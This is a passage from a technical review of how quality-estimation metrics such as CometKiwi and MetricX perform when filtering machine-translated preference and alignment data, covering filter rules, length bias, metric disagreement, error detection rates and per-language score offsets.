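| E: prompt damaged | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The decisions below use thresholds of 0.75 for the mean and 0.70 for the minimum, a gap cap of 0.10 and a retention share of 60%.

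| Rule | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A, B, D, E | C |
| Minimum | A | B, C, D, E |
| Gap cap | A, C, E | B, D |
| Fixed retention, ranked by mean | A, B, D | C, E |

The mean does badly here. It keeps pair B because the good scores of the prompt and the rejected response offset the chosen response's bad score, even though the damage may well have made the chosen response the worse one. It drops only pair C, whose label is probably still right because both responses lost about the same amount. The minimum drops both B and C. The gap cap correctly drops B and keeps C, because the gap is the closest estimate available from the scores of $d_w - d_l$, the difference in losses that determines whether a label stays correct. But it also keeps pair E, where the prompt may no longer match the responses. Adding a separate threshold for the prompt would fix this, leaving A and C.

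The gap cap can also be one-sided, dropping a pair only if the chosen response scores much lower than the rejected one. This would keep pair D, whose label is probably right, but the model would then train on a garbled rejected response (see section 2). If the collection includes English quality scores, the cap could be looser for pairs with large English margins, because it takes larger translation errors to make their labels wrong.

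#### Noise in the scores

The gap between the two responses' scores is more sensitive to scoring errors than the mean of three scores. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$ in the mean and $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ in the gap, about 2.4 times as large. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a gap cap of 0.10 would drop about 16% of pairs whose responses were translated equally well. The errors for two responses to the same prompt are probably correlated, since the responses share a topic and vocabulary, and a correlation of 0.5 would lower the figure to about 5%. Vajda and colleagues set a minimum gap of 0.05 between two Slovene translations so that such noise would not be mistaken for a preference. A filter with a cap below 0.05 would often drop pairs because of noise.

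The minimum has a different drawback. A pair fails if any of its three texts falls below the threshold, so if 10% of texts do, independently of one another, about 27% of pairs fail. A developer who chose the threshold by looking at single texts would lose far more data than expected.

#### Fixing the share instead of the threshold

Keeping a fixed share of the pairs comes from work on training data for translation systems. In *There's no Data Like Better Data*, Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) scored tens of millions of sentence pairs with neural QE models and kept the highest-scoring half. Earlier filters mostly looked for text that wasn't a translation at all, though some included a QE component. On a 2023 English-to-German test set, a system trained on the half that CometKiwi selected scored 82.9 on COMET-22, a metric that compares output with a reference translation. Systems trained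 on the full data and on a random half scored 81.8 and 80.8, respectively. But the QE filter let through some of the noise typical of web pages, and Peter and colleagues recommend running a conventional filter first.

Filtering by a fixed share avoids the need to work out what a score of 0.75 means, which is hard because the same score can mean different things in different models. When Ibrahim and colleagues rescaled all scores from 0 to 1, the same professional translations averaged 0.62 with MetricX and 0.33 with CometKiwi. Scores also differ by language, so they described a filtering scheme with a separate threshold for each language pair.

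However, the share of bad pairs in a collection doesn't depend on the share that a developer decides to keep. If 5% of the pairs are corrupted, keeping half discards good pairs that make up at least 45% of the collection. If 60% are corrupted, at least a fifth of the kept half is corrupted too, however good the scores are. Fixed retention is also affected by any faults in the scores it ranks by, as pair B shows.

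### Long responses

Alignment responses often run to several paragraphs, but QE models were trained mostly on single sentences. In the DA data that Rei and colleagues used to fine-tune CometKiwi, the average source text had between 12 and 27 tokens, depending on the language pair. The models also have input limits. MetricX-24 accepts segments of up to 512 tokens, twice as many as its predecessor. MetricX-25 is based on Gemma 3, which can handle 128,000 tokens, but most of the human ratings used to train it are still for short texts.

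If software cuts off a response at the limit, errors after that point can't affect the score. The alternative is to score each sentence separately, which again requires combining scores. If nine sentences in a response score 0.88 and one scores 0.40, the average is still 0.83. Taking the lowest score would catch the bad sentence, but it would also penalise longer responses. If a sound sentence has a 3% chance of getting a bad score by mistake, a response of three sound sentences fails 9% of the time and a response of ten fails 26% of the time. Scoring sentences separately also misses errors that show up only across sentences, such as a pronoun with the wrong gender.

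#### The length penalty

QE models tend to give longer texts lower scores, even when the texts are within the models' length limits. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this with professionally revised translations from English into ten languages, which they treated as free of errors. They started with the first segment of each document, one or two sentences long, then added the next segments one at a time until they had five. All passages were under 500 tokens. Since every added segment was correct, the score should have stayed about the same.

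| QE model | Drop from one segment to five (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 |
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0–8.0 |
| AutoMQM, fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 | 1.7–5.3 |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8–8.6 |
| AutoMQM, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5–9.3 |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B | 5.4–13.5 |

The ranges span the ten languages. AutoMQM has an LLM list the errors in a translation. Scores fell for every model in every language, and about 80% of the documents followed the trend.

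Some of the drop could be legitimate, because MQM adds up errors and even a good translator makes a few. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale. To explain MetricX's drop of 4 to 8 points over four added segments, the translations would need a minor error in every second to fourth segment. That seems like a lot for text that professionals had revised, so at least part of the drop is probably bias.

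Zhang and colleagues also inserted errors in the first segment. After a major error, MetricX's score changed less as they added correct text, but a minor error barely changed the length penalty. The penalty therefore matters most among good or nearly good texts, where most filters have to set their cutoff.

#### Two translations of the same text

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared shorter and longer translations of the same text. An LLM rephrased existing translations, and two professional annotators per language checked each pair of versions. The team kept 1,759 pairs that both annotators judged equal in quality. A model without length bias would score the shorter version higher half the time.

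| QE model | Shorter version scored higher, from English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| AutoMQM, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

Ties count as half. The column for translation from English covers 844 pairs, so chance alone could shift each figure in it by about 3 points either way. Only MetricX and Gemini therefore show a clear bias there, and their biases are opposite. Translation from English is the direction that matters for translated alignment data, and CometKiwi looks neutral in it.

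That neutrality doesn't help much with preference pairs, because the chosen and rejected responses are different texts rather than two wordings of the same text. The longer response usually has more content, so the experiment with added segments is more relevant here.

#### Causes and remedies

Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX's penalty to its training data, in which long texts with a perfect score are rare, so the model learned to associate length with errors. Larger versions of MetricX-24 were no less biased in the test with equal-quality translations, which suggests that the problem isn't a lack of capacity.

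Their remedy is to train the model to predict errors per unit of length, then multiply its prediction by the length. This reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments, while accuracy on standard tests stayed within 1.5 points of the original. Supplying a reference translation also reduced the bias, but developers who translate alignment data don't have one.

Predicting errors per unit of length requires retraining the model. A developer with a finished QE model could instead score trusted translations of different lengths, measure how much the score falls with length, and add that amount back. Comparing responses only with others of similar length would have much the same effect. Correcting for length is probably more important with MetricX-25, because Juraska and colleagues removed the upper limit of 25 on its error scores to better match human totals for long documents.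 A total that grows with length is a poor basis for comparing a long response with a short one.

#### If the chosen responses are longer

No experiment has measured how the length penalty affects preference pairs, so this estimate is inferred from the experiment with added segments. If the penalty is roughly linear, MetricX takes off 1 to 2 points for each added segment. Suppose the chosen response has five segments, the rejected response has two, and both translations are perfect. The chosen response then scores 3 to 6 points lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a gap of 0.03 to 0.06, or 30% to 60% of a cap of 0.10. With the invented noise from the earlier example ($\sigma = 0.05$, unrelated errors), the share of undamaged pairs that the cap drops would rise from 16% to between 19% and 30%.

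The length penalty also affects the minimum, because the longer response will more often have the lowest score. In a collection where chosen responses tend to be longer, either rule would remove more of the pairs with a long chosen response than of those with a short one. The penalty can also hide translation damage when the chosen response is the shorter one. If that response has lost a few points in translation, its smaller length penalty may cancel the loss and make the pair look balanced.

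A filter with this bias would change what a reward model learns about length from the remaining data. That might help, since reward models often learn to favor long answers from preference data, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward based on length alone reproduced much of the gain from training. But a developer who wanted to reduce that tendency would do better to correct for length deliberately. A simple way to check for the bias is to compare the average difference in length between chosen and rejected responses before and after filtering.

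### Different metrics keep different data

A developer also has to choose a QE model, and the choice can matter a great deal. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX to each select the best 80,000 examples from the same pool of 10 million translations. They measured the overlap between selections with the Jaccard index, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either.

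| Selections compared | Jaccard index | Shared examples (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi and MetricX | 0.0307 | 4,800 |
| CometKiwi and xCOMET | 0.0293 | 4,600 |
| xCOMET and MetricX | 0.0002 | 30 |

The last column is calculated from the index and the size of the sets. Two random selections of this size would share about 640 examples. CometKiwi's selection shared about seven times that many with each of the others, but each overlap was only 6% of its selection. The xCOMET and MetricX selections shared far fewer than 640. Pombal and colleagues take this as a sign that the metrics reward different aspects of a translation.

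The figures overstate how much filters for alignment data would disagree. Selecting the best 0.8% of a pool depends on tiny differences between translations that are all very good. Dropping the worst 20% is easier, and two filters that did so would keep mostly the same pairs even if they chose at random. The overlap between the pairs they drop is therefore a better measure of their agreement.

Averaging several metrics may not help when they disagree. In the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, simple averages diluted the signal from the strongest evaluators.

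#### Testing a filter with its own metric

Pombal and colleagues then trained a small translation model on each selection and scored its output with all three metrics. The English-to-Chinese results show what they call metric interference, the distortion that occurs when researchers use the same metric, or related ones, both to develop a system and to evaluate it.

| Training data selected by | CometKiwi score | xCOMET score | MetricX score (lower is better) |
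|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | **73.0** | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | **74.8** | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | **2.44** |

On each metric, the model trained on data selected with that metric scored best. All three filters beat random choice on all three metrics, so filtering improved the data, but the table doesn't show which filter was best.

For German to English, as for Chinese to English, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored best on every metric, including xCOMET and MetricX. The results for English to German were mixed. The model trained on xCOMET's selection had a higher xCOMET score than the random baseline (63.0 against 61.2), but its CometKiwi score was lower (59.2 against 65.8) and its MetricX error score was higher (10.1 against 6.7). A developer who checked only xCOMET would have concluded that the filter worked.

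Switching to a second metric is not a complete safeguard, because many metrics were trained on the same human ratings and share their biases. In a 2024 WMT competition, one system used the metric COMET to choose among its own candidate translations. Automatic metrics ranked it first in every language pair, but human judges did not. Choosing among candidates distorts scores more than filtering does, as Pombal and colleagues also found, but filtering carries the same kind of risk.

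The simplest version of this mistake with filtered preference pairs is to report that the average CometKiwi score went up after filtering with CometKiwi, which has to happen if the filter drops the texts with the lowest scores. A better test is to mix some kept pairs with some dropped ones and have native speakers choose the better response in each, without telling them which pairs the filter dropped. If the filter works, their choices should match the preference labels more often for the kept pairs than for the dropped ones.

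## What quality estimation catches and misses in alignment data

To measure directly how well QE filters preference pairs, researchers would start with translated pairs whose labels native speakers had confirmed. They would then damage some of the pairs in known ways, such as removing a "not" from the chosen response, changing a dose or leaving one response in English. Native speakers would check that the damage had made the label invalid. A QE model would score all the pairs, and a filter would drop the lowest-scoring 20%. For each type of damage, the researchers would report a detection rate, which is the share of the damaged pairs that the filter dropped. QE would have to beat 20%, the rate for a filter that dropped pairs at random.

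Some pairs should get harmless edits, such as swapping in a synonym, to test whether the filter reacts to damage or to any unusual wording. The native speakers should also label the English originals, because people often disagree with a label even without translation. In *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), four bilingual annotators relabelled 100 English and 100 Burmese examples from a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On average, they matched the original label on only 71% of the English examples.

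*XQ-MEval* (2026) describes how to build translations with a known number of errors, from zero to five, by merging versions of a correct translation that each contain one error. It does this for nine target languages, including Lao and Sinhala. But no published study seems to have planted errors in preference pairs to test quality estimation, so the share it would detect is still unknown.

### Seven test sets in 11 languages

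The closest evidence comes from Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*. They translated seven English test sets into 11 languages, mostly with GPT-5-mini. Four test how models handle harmful and harmless requests, two contain mathematics problems, and one contains real conversations with chatbots. The sets consist of single prompts and conversations without competing responses, but the study includes both a QE score and a label check for the same translated prompts.

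For the label check, Gemma-3-12B classified each of 1,213 safety prompts as harmful or benign, in English and in every translation, without access to the other versions. This gave 14,556 classifications.

| Test set | Prompts | Mean CometKiwi score | Label matches the English one |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.854 | 99.2% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 200 | 0.858 | 89.7% |
| XSTest | 450 | 0.858 | 90.2% |
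| WildJailbreak | 250 | 0.828 | about 91% |

The figure for WildJailbreak follows from the other three and the overall agreement of 92.6%. The two sets with the highest QE scores have the lowest agreement, while StrongREJECT, which scores 0.004 lower, has almost perfect agreement. Of the prompts that Gemma classified as harmful in English, it classified 6.7% as benign in translation.

Bengali had the highest mean QE score, 0.86, and Arabic the lowest, 0.81, but their harmful-to-benign rates were nearly the same, at 8.5% and 8.1%. Al Sahili and colleagues warn against comparing QE scores between languages (see section 5), so these results mainly show that a high mean score doesn't guarantee stable labels.

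#### How many labels really changed

The QE scores are means, so they don't establish that QE misses the wrong labels on a tenth of XSTest prompts. If the prompts with changed labels scored 0.76 and the rest scored 0.869, the mean would still be 0.858, and a filter could easily find most of the changed prompts.

The label judge also makes many mistakes. Gemma agreed with the dataset's label on only 88.7% of the English prompts and on an average of 86.7% of the translations. It labeled a prompt and its translation differently in 7.4% of cases, and because there are only two possible labels, exactly one of the two answers matched the dataset each time. Since accuracy fell by 2 points, Gemma must have gone from right to wrong in about 4.7% of cases and from wrong to right in about 2.7%.

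Translation can hardly have corrected 2.7% of the labels, so those changes are almost certainly noise in the judge, and some of the 4.7% must be noise too. If noise were equally common in both directions, translation would have changed about 2% of the labels. That estimate could be too high, because when a judge is usually right, noise has more right answers to change than wrong ones. It could also be too low, because Gemma may have missed some real changes. Al Sahili and colleagues also treat the drop in accuracy, which was at most 3.5 points in any language, as only a rough indication. The 2% estimate is close to the roughly 3% from PolyGuard's human annotators (section 2).

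The harmful-to-benign rate contains the same noise. It is 6.7%, below the overall disagreement rate of 7.4%, so prompts that Gemma judged benign in English must have switched to harmful more than 7.4% of the time. If the main problem were translations that softened harmful requests, harmful prompts should have switched more often than benign ones.

Borderline requests explain the differences between test sets. StrongREJECT contains plainly harmful requests, whereas JBB-Behaviors and XSTest deliberately include borderline ones, such as a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If a judge's verdict on such a prompt is uncertain in English, a small shift in wording can change it, even if the translation is good.

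Preference pairs with small English margins (section 2) are borderline in the same way, and a collection's mean QE score doesn't show how common they are.

A group's mean score gives some indication of its translation quality. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) examined five test sets in 20 European languages and found more mistranslations in the sets with lower COMET scores. Laskar and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate on translations with lower average scores (section 2). Developers can therefore reasonably use mean scores to choose a translator or to decide which part of a collection to inspect, but not to identify the bad pairs.

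#### Text left in English

Al Sahili and colleagues had already checked the structure of the translations, for example whether every message in a conversation was present. They then ran language identification software, which recognises a text's language partly from its script, and found 274 texts still in English. These were 1.2% of all texts, but 179 of them were in XSTest, where they made up 3.6% of the texts.

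CometKiwi may well give untranslated texts good scores. It takes a source and a translation as input, but not the target language, and an English copy of an English sentence preserves the meaning perfectly. XSTest tied for the highest mean score despite having by far the largest share of untranslated texts among the sets that CometKiwi scored. If all of those texts had scored zero, the rest would have needed to average 0.89, well above the mean of any other set. This suggests that the copies didn't score very badly, though it doesn't prove that they scored well.

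The untranslated texts also make the label check look slightly better than it should, because a judge will normally give the same label to the same English text twice. Language identification can find these texts with little compute, provided it ignores code and other text that should stay in English.

Al Sahili and colleagues left the real conversations out of the QE analysis because many run to several paragraphs or contain code. These texts most resemble chatbot responses, so the study has no QE scores for the kind of text developers most need to filter. A bilingual human check is under way but has no results yet. The team's other automatic check, an LLM judge that compared each translation with its source, found hardly any problems (section 6).

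### Scores and ratings for individual prompts

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares QE scores with human ratings of individual texts, which are what a filter works on. The texts came from MultiJail, a collection of prompts intended to draw harmful answers from models. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali each rated 315 translated prompts from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent).

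| Language | Rank correlation with CometKiwi | Rank correlation with xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Thai | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 0.10 | 0.18 |

These correlations are low. Of the 945 translations, 40 (about 4%) received a rating of 1 or 2. If scores and ratings followed a joint normal distribution, dropping the 20% of prompts with the lowest CometKiwi scores would catch about 40% of the worst 4% in Bengali and Thai, and about 26% in Chinese. These estimates are rough because the ratings have only five levels and nearly nine in ten are a 4 or a 5. The filter could catch more if the worst translations get especially low scores.

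Some of the mistranslations would clearly invalidate a label. In the Bengali version of a prompt about which drugs would be most profitable to sell to children, "drugs" became a word for medicine. Another prompt, about how to hot-wire a car, became a question about how to warm one up. If the chosen response to the second prompt were a refusal and the rejected one an explanation, the refusal would make no sense in Bengali.

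Zhang, Patel and colleagues also looked for prompts that drew unsafe answers more often in one language than their statistical model predicted. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in this gap, although bad mistranslations were overrepresented among the most extreme cases.

### Planted errors

*Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the error-planting part of a direct test. Two translation experts took professional Greek translations of English sentences and wrote 1,850 altered versions, each with one deliberate error from among 15 types, while making sure the Greek still read naturally. CometKiwi scored the correct translation above the altered one 94.5% of the time.

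That is easier than filtering, because both versions translate the same sentence (section 1). Whether a filter would drop the damaged version depends on how far the error lowers its score.

A rough conversion is possible. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who built the Last Translation Benchmark, note that most CometKiwi scores lie between 0.60 and 0.80. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 would fit that range. If an error lowers the score by $\delta$, a filter that drops the lowest 20% then catches the following share of the damaged translations:

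$$d = \Phi\left(-0.84 + \frac{\delta}{0.05}\right)$$

Here $-0.84$ is the 20th percentile of a standard normal distribution. The last column of this table applies the formula to the average drops that Kalogeros and colleagues measured.

| Planted error | Correct version scored higher | Average drop in score | Estimated share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles swapped (who did what to whom) | 99.3% | 0.156 | 99% |
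| Information missing | 99.3% | 0.120 | 94% |
| Negation | 99.3% | 0.105 | 90% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 96.0% | 0.040 | 48% |
| Modality ("may" for "must") | 98.0% | 0.037 | 46% |
| Number | 89.3% | 0.015 | 29% |
| Pronoun | 89.3% | 0.013 | 28% |
| Tense or aspect | 82.7% | 0.011 | 27% |
| Date or time | 72.0% | 0.003 | 22% |

A translation with a wrong date is hardly more likely to be in the bottom 20% of scores than one with the correct date, even though CometKiwi scored the correct version higher in 72% of cases. It scored the correct version above one with a modality error 98% of the time, but the difference is so small that a filter would miss about half of these errors. These estimates depend on the assumed spread of scores. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the share of negation errors in the bottom 20% falls from 90% to 58%, and the share of number errors falls from 29%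 to 24%.

A wrong number lowers the score by about as much as harmless differences do. In the length experiment in section 3, four extra segments of correct text lowered CometKiwi's score by 1.5 to 5.6 points out of 100, while a wrong number lowers it by 1.5. This matters for alignment data because two responses may differ only in one number, for example in an arithmetic problem or advice about a dose.

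Simple tools do better on such errors. Kalogeros and colleagues also tested five sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into a vector and measure how similar two vectors are. All five beat CometKiwi on numbers (97% to 99%) and dates (93% to 100%), but were worse on tense and pronouns. Software can also compare the digits directly. Al Sahili and colleagues did this for their mathematics problems and found that at least 98.6% of the numbers reappeared in every language.

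The Greek sentences average only about 25 words, and an error would lower the score of a longer response less. If the score of a ten-sentence response is roughly the average of its sentence scores, a negation error in one sentence lowers it by about 0.01 instead of 0.105. The estimated share of negation errors caught then falls from 90% to 26% if the scores of long responses vary as much as those of single sentences, or to about 43% if the ten sentence scores vary independently, which makes their average vary less.

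#### Negation and other critical errors

The good result for negation is somewhat surprising. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of errors in farm machinery manuals, cites an earlier adversarial test in which a strong QE model missed antonyms and removed negations. It also describes a 2021 WMT competition for detecting critical errors, such as a lost negation or a wrong number. The best English-to-German system had a correlation of only 0.55 with the human labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

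Different models and test sentences could explain the gap, and one study of Greek isn't enough to settle the matter. Lost negations may also be less of a problem than before. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that current LLMs preserve negation accurately, though slightly less often than they preserve affirmative statements. The researchers checked this with an LLM judge and used CometKiwi only for overall quality because of earlier reports that metrics misjudge negation.

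Metrics also miss other kinds of errors. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, planted errors that scholars had seen in LLM translations, such as a duke becoming a king. Every metric they tried could tell a real translation from an unrelated text or a jumble of words, but each missed some types of subtler error. MetricX-24 did best overall. Classical Chinese is far from the languages these metrics were trained on, and the translations were into English, so the study is better evidence of which types of error get through than of how often they would do so in alignment data.

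#### Accepting and rejecting real translations

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested decisions to accept or reject translations, which resemble filtering. Professional translators had marked the errors in machine translations of biomedical texts from English into five languages. The correct decision was to reject any translation with a major or critical error and accept the rest. For each QE model, the researchers fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores, one for translations to accept and one for those to reject.

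xCOMET led to the right decision 63.8% of the time and MetricX-QE 59.6%. Back-translation, in which software translates the text back into English and measures its similarity to the original, reached 68.9%. The researchers' own method reached 75.8%. It has an LLM write questions about the source and answer them twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation, and treats different answers as a sign of an error.

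These accuracies combine missed errors with false alarms, so they don't give a detection rate. They also depend on how many of the translations were acceptable. But they show how much harder it is to accept or reject single texts than to rank two versions of a sentence. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) lists detecting errors accurately and balancing missed errors against false alarms among the field's persistent challenges.

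### Higher scores for worse translations

The Last Translation Benchmark goes further than planted errors by collecting examples from people who saw real machine translators fail. A contributor writes a difficult text, a correct translation, and one or more rules that describe what a translation must get right. The text qualifies only if most of the machine translations break a rule and the human translation passes. The first version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages.

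One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Three leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a form of *sestra*, which implies that the nurses are women. The translation looks fine without the rule, which requires an LLM to check that one word.

On 911 of the text examples, QE scores put the translations in the wrong order.

| | Human translation | Google Translate |
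|---|---|---|
| Passes all rules (Gemma 4 as checker) | 99.1% | 2.9% |
| CometKiwi score | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| MetricX-24 QE score | 78.9 | 82.8 |
| Human rating, without seeing the rules | 81.4 | 39.4 |

All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The human translations were bound to pass the rules, since each contributor wrote both. But the last row comes from other annotators, who rated a sample of the translations before seeing any rules and preferred the human versions by a wide margin. Both QE models scored the human versions lower.

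In another experiment, Zouhar and colleagues gave LLM translators the rules in advance. The share of translations that passed rose from 7.2% to 89.8%, and the score from the version of MetricX that uses a reference translation rose from 78.1 to 85.5. Although the translations had clearly improved, the average MetricX-24 QE score fell from 81.7 to 79.7.

This result shows what QE models can miss, but not how often they miss it. Contributors looked for texts on which most current translators fail, and only 14% of the examples are translations from English into another language. The texts average 19 words. Obvious errors, such as truncated or garbled text, would be much more common in ordinary alignment data, and a filter would do better on those.

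The nurse example does resemble an important kind of corruption. If a user asks which runners hold the record, the chosen and rejected responses might differ only in whether they call the runners men or women. Mistranslating that one word would make the chosen response wrong but barely affect the quality of the translation as a whole.

### Which corruptions are visible to a QE model

Because a QE model's input is only a source text and its translation (section 3), even a much better model would miss some corruptions.

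| Corruption | Visible in the source and translation? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing text, or a refusal in place of a translation | Yes | Often caught, especially in short texts |
| Reversed or otherwise wrong meaning | Yes | Depends on the error and the length of the text |
| Wrong number or date | Yes | Mostly missed, but easy to find by comparing digits |
| Text left in English | Only if the model knows the target language | Language identification is more reliable |
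| Small error that decides between the two responses | The error is visible, but its importance is not | Caught only if the error lowers the score enough |
| Accurate translation with a wrong label | No | Missed, except by accident |

A more sensitive QE model could find more small errors, including the ones that decide between responses. It would also drop more pairs with small errors that don't matter, because it can't tell the two kinds apart without the competing response. Replacing "cold" with "cool" in advice about a stain is harmless in most pairs, but it could make the label wrong if the two responses differ only in water temperature.

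An accurate translation can still have a wrong label, as with the rhymes for "Moon" in section 2. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found subtler cases when they examined 30 prompts that had perfect translation ratings but drew unexpectedly unsafe answers. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of the 30 prompts. In 5 of those 12, the meaning was intact, but the request came across as less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English. The researchers picked these prompts because they were extreme cases, so they don't indicate how common the problem is. But if a request sounds less threatening, a refusal may no longer be the better response, and a translation quality score can't detect that.

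QE has the same limit when researchers translate test sets. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) explains that QE models are inconsistent on longer texts and can't evaluate whether a translation preserves the content of a question and its answers. The paper therefore adds an LLM judge to compare translations of multiple-choice questions.

### What a filter leaves behind

Even a filter that catches a fair share of corrupted pairs may improve a collection only slightly, because most pairs are already sound. The numbers below are invented, but the 40% detection rate is consistent with the rough estimate for bad translations into Bengali and Thai.

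A developer has 10,000 translated pairs, of which 6% (600) are corrupted. The filter drops the 2,000 pairs with the lowest scores and catches 40% of the corrupted ones.

| | Corrupted | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |
| Dropped | 240 | 1,760 | 2,000 |
| Kept | 360 | 7,640 | 8,000 |

The filter lowers the share of corrupted pairs from 6% to 4.5%, but it discards about seven sound pairs for every corrupted pair it removes.

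In general, if $c$ is the share of corrupted pairs before filtering, $d$ the detection rate and $k$ the retention, the share afterwards is

$$c' = \frac{c\,(1-d)}{k}$$

The filter helps only if the detection rate $d$ is greater than $1-k$, the share of all pairs that it drops. With 80% retention, a detection rate of 20% would leave the share of flawed pairs at 6%, while a rate of 60% would lower it to 3% and a rate of 90% to 0.75%. Dropping more pairs raises the detection rate but also removes more sound data, so a stricter threshold isn't always better.

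A developer can often replace the 1,760 lost sound pairs by translating more English preference data, which is plentiful. The loss is more serious if the dropped pairs are concentrated in one subject or among long responses, which section 3 gives some reason to expect.

The developer could also use the scores to decide what to check instead of what to discard. In the example, 12% of the 2,000 low-scoring pairs are corrupted, twice the rate in the whole collection, so native speakers who started with those pairs would find corrupted ones twice as fast as by checking at random. They could also return the sound pairs to the training data. To find any of the 360 corrupted pairs with acceptable scores, they would also have to check a sample of the pairs the filter kept.

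## How quality estimation fails in different language pairs

Filtering preference data translated from English into several languages with one QE model and one threshold can fail in two ways. In some languages, the model may barely distinguish good translations from bad ones, so no threshold works well. In others, it may rank translations well but score them higher or lower than equally good translations in other languages, so a shared threshold is too lenient for one language and too strict for another.

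### Ranking translations and comparing languages

Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026), in *INDICQE-APE*, separate these abilities with a simple formula. The score of a text $x$ in language $\ell$ is

$$m(x) = a_\ell + b_\ell \, q(x)$$

where $q(x)$ is the quality that human raters see, $b_\ell$ is the slope (how strongly the score responds to quality), and $a_\ell$ is the per-language offset.

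Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1 and that the slope is 0.4 in two languages, with an offset of 0.55 in the first and 0.45 in the second. With a threshold of 0.80, a text passes if its quality is at least $(0.80 - 0.55)/0.4 = 0.625$ in the first language and $(0.80 - 0.45)/0.4 = 0.875$ in the second. If quality is normally distributed in both languages with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the filter keeps about 80% of the texts in the first language and 20% in the second.

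Offsets do the most harm when the languages with worse translations have higher offsets. Suppose the average quality is 0.60 in the first language and 0.80 in the second. The average scores are then 0.79 and 0.77, so the first language looks slightly better. The same threshold keeps 43% of the texts in the first language but only 31% in the second. For the same reason, Bengali's high average score in section 4 is weak evidence that its translations were good.

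The offset has no effect on ranking within a language, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. Ranking depends on the slope and on random error in the scores. If the error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and quality has a standard deviation of $s$, the correlation between score and quality is

$$r = \frac{b_\ell \, s}{\sqrt{b_\ell^2 s^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

A flat slope or noisy scores lower this correlation, and so does a set of translations that hardly differ in quality.

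The offset does not affect some of the filtering rules in section 3. Both responses in a preference pair are in the same language, so the offset cancels when a filter subtracts one score from the other. A gap cap therefore needs no correction for the offset, but its effect still depends on the slope. A cap of 0.10 allows a quality difference of 0.25 if the slope is 0.4, and 0.50 if the slope is 0.2. The full offset affects thresholds for the mean or the minimum. It affects fixed retention only if the developer ranks several languages in one list.

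### Nine language pairs in IndicQE-APE

IndicQE-APE combines human ratings from WMT competitions between 2020 and 2024 with newer ratings for English to Malayalam. Six of its nine language pairs go from English into an Indian language, and the other three go from Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala into English. The test set has 12,730 translations with DA ratings. Kanojia and colleagues deliberately included many difficult translations, such as those the raters disagreed on.

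They tested three trained QE models and six prompted LLMs. CometKiwi-XL, a larger 2023 version of CometKiwi, ranked translations best, with a rank correlation of 0.671 averaged over the nine language pairs. GPT-5.5 reached 0.623, the 2022 version of CometKiwi 0.621, and xCOMET-XL 0.498.

These averages conceal large differences between the pairs. The table covers translation from English, the direction that matters for alignment data.

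| Target language | CometKiwi-XL | GPT-5.5 | xCOMET-XL | Worst 5% caught by CometKiwi-XL (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 87% |
| Tamil | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 87% |
| Gujarati | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 81% |
| Hindi | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 72% |
| Malayalam | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 64% |
| Telugu | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 42% |

The last column gives the detection rate implied by the CometKiwi-XL correlation for a filter that drops the lowest-scoring 20%, under the same normal-distribution assumption as in section 4. This filter would catch about nine in ten of the worst Tamil translations but fewer than half of the worst Telugu ones. Translations into English were easier to judge, with CometKiwi-XL correlations ranging from 0.70 for Sinhala to 0.86 for Estonian.

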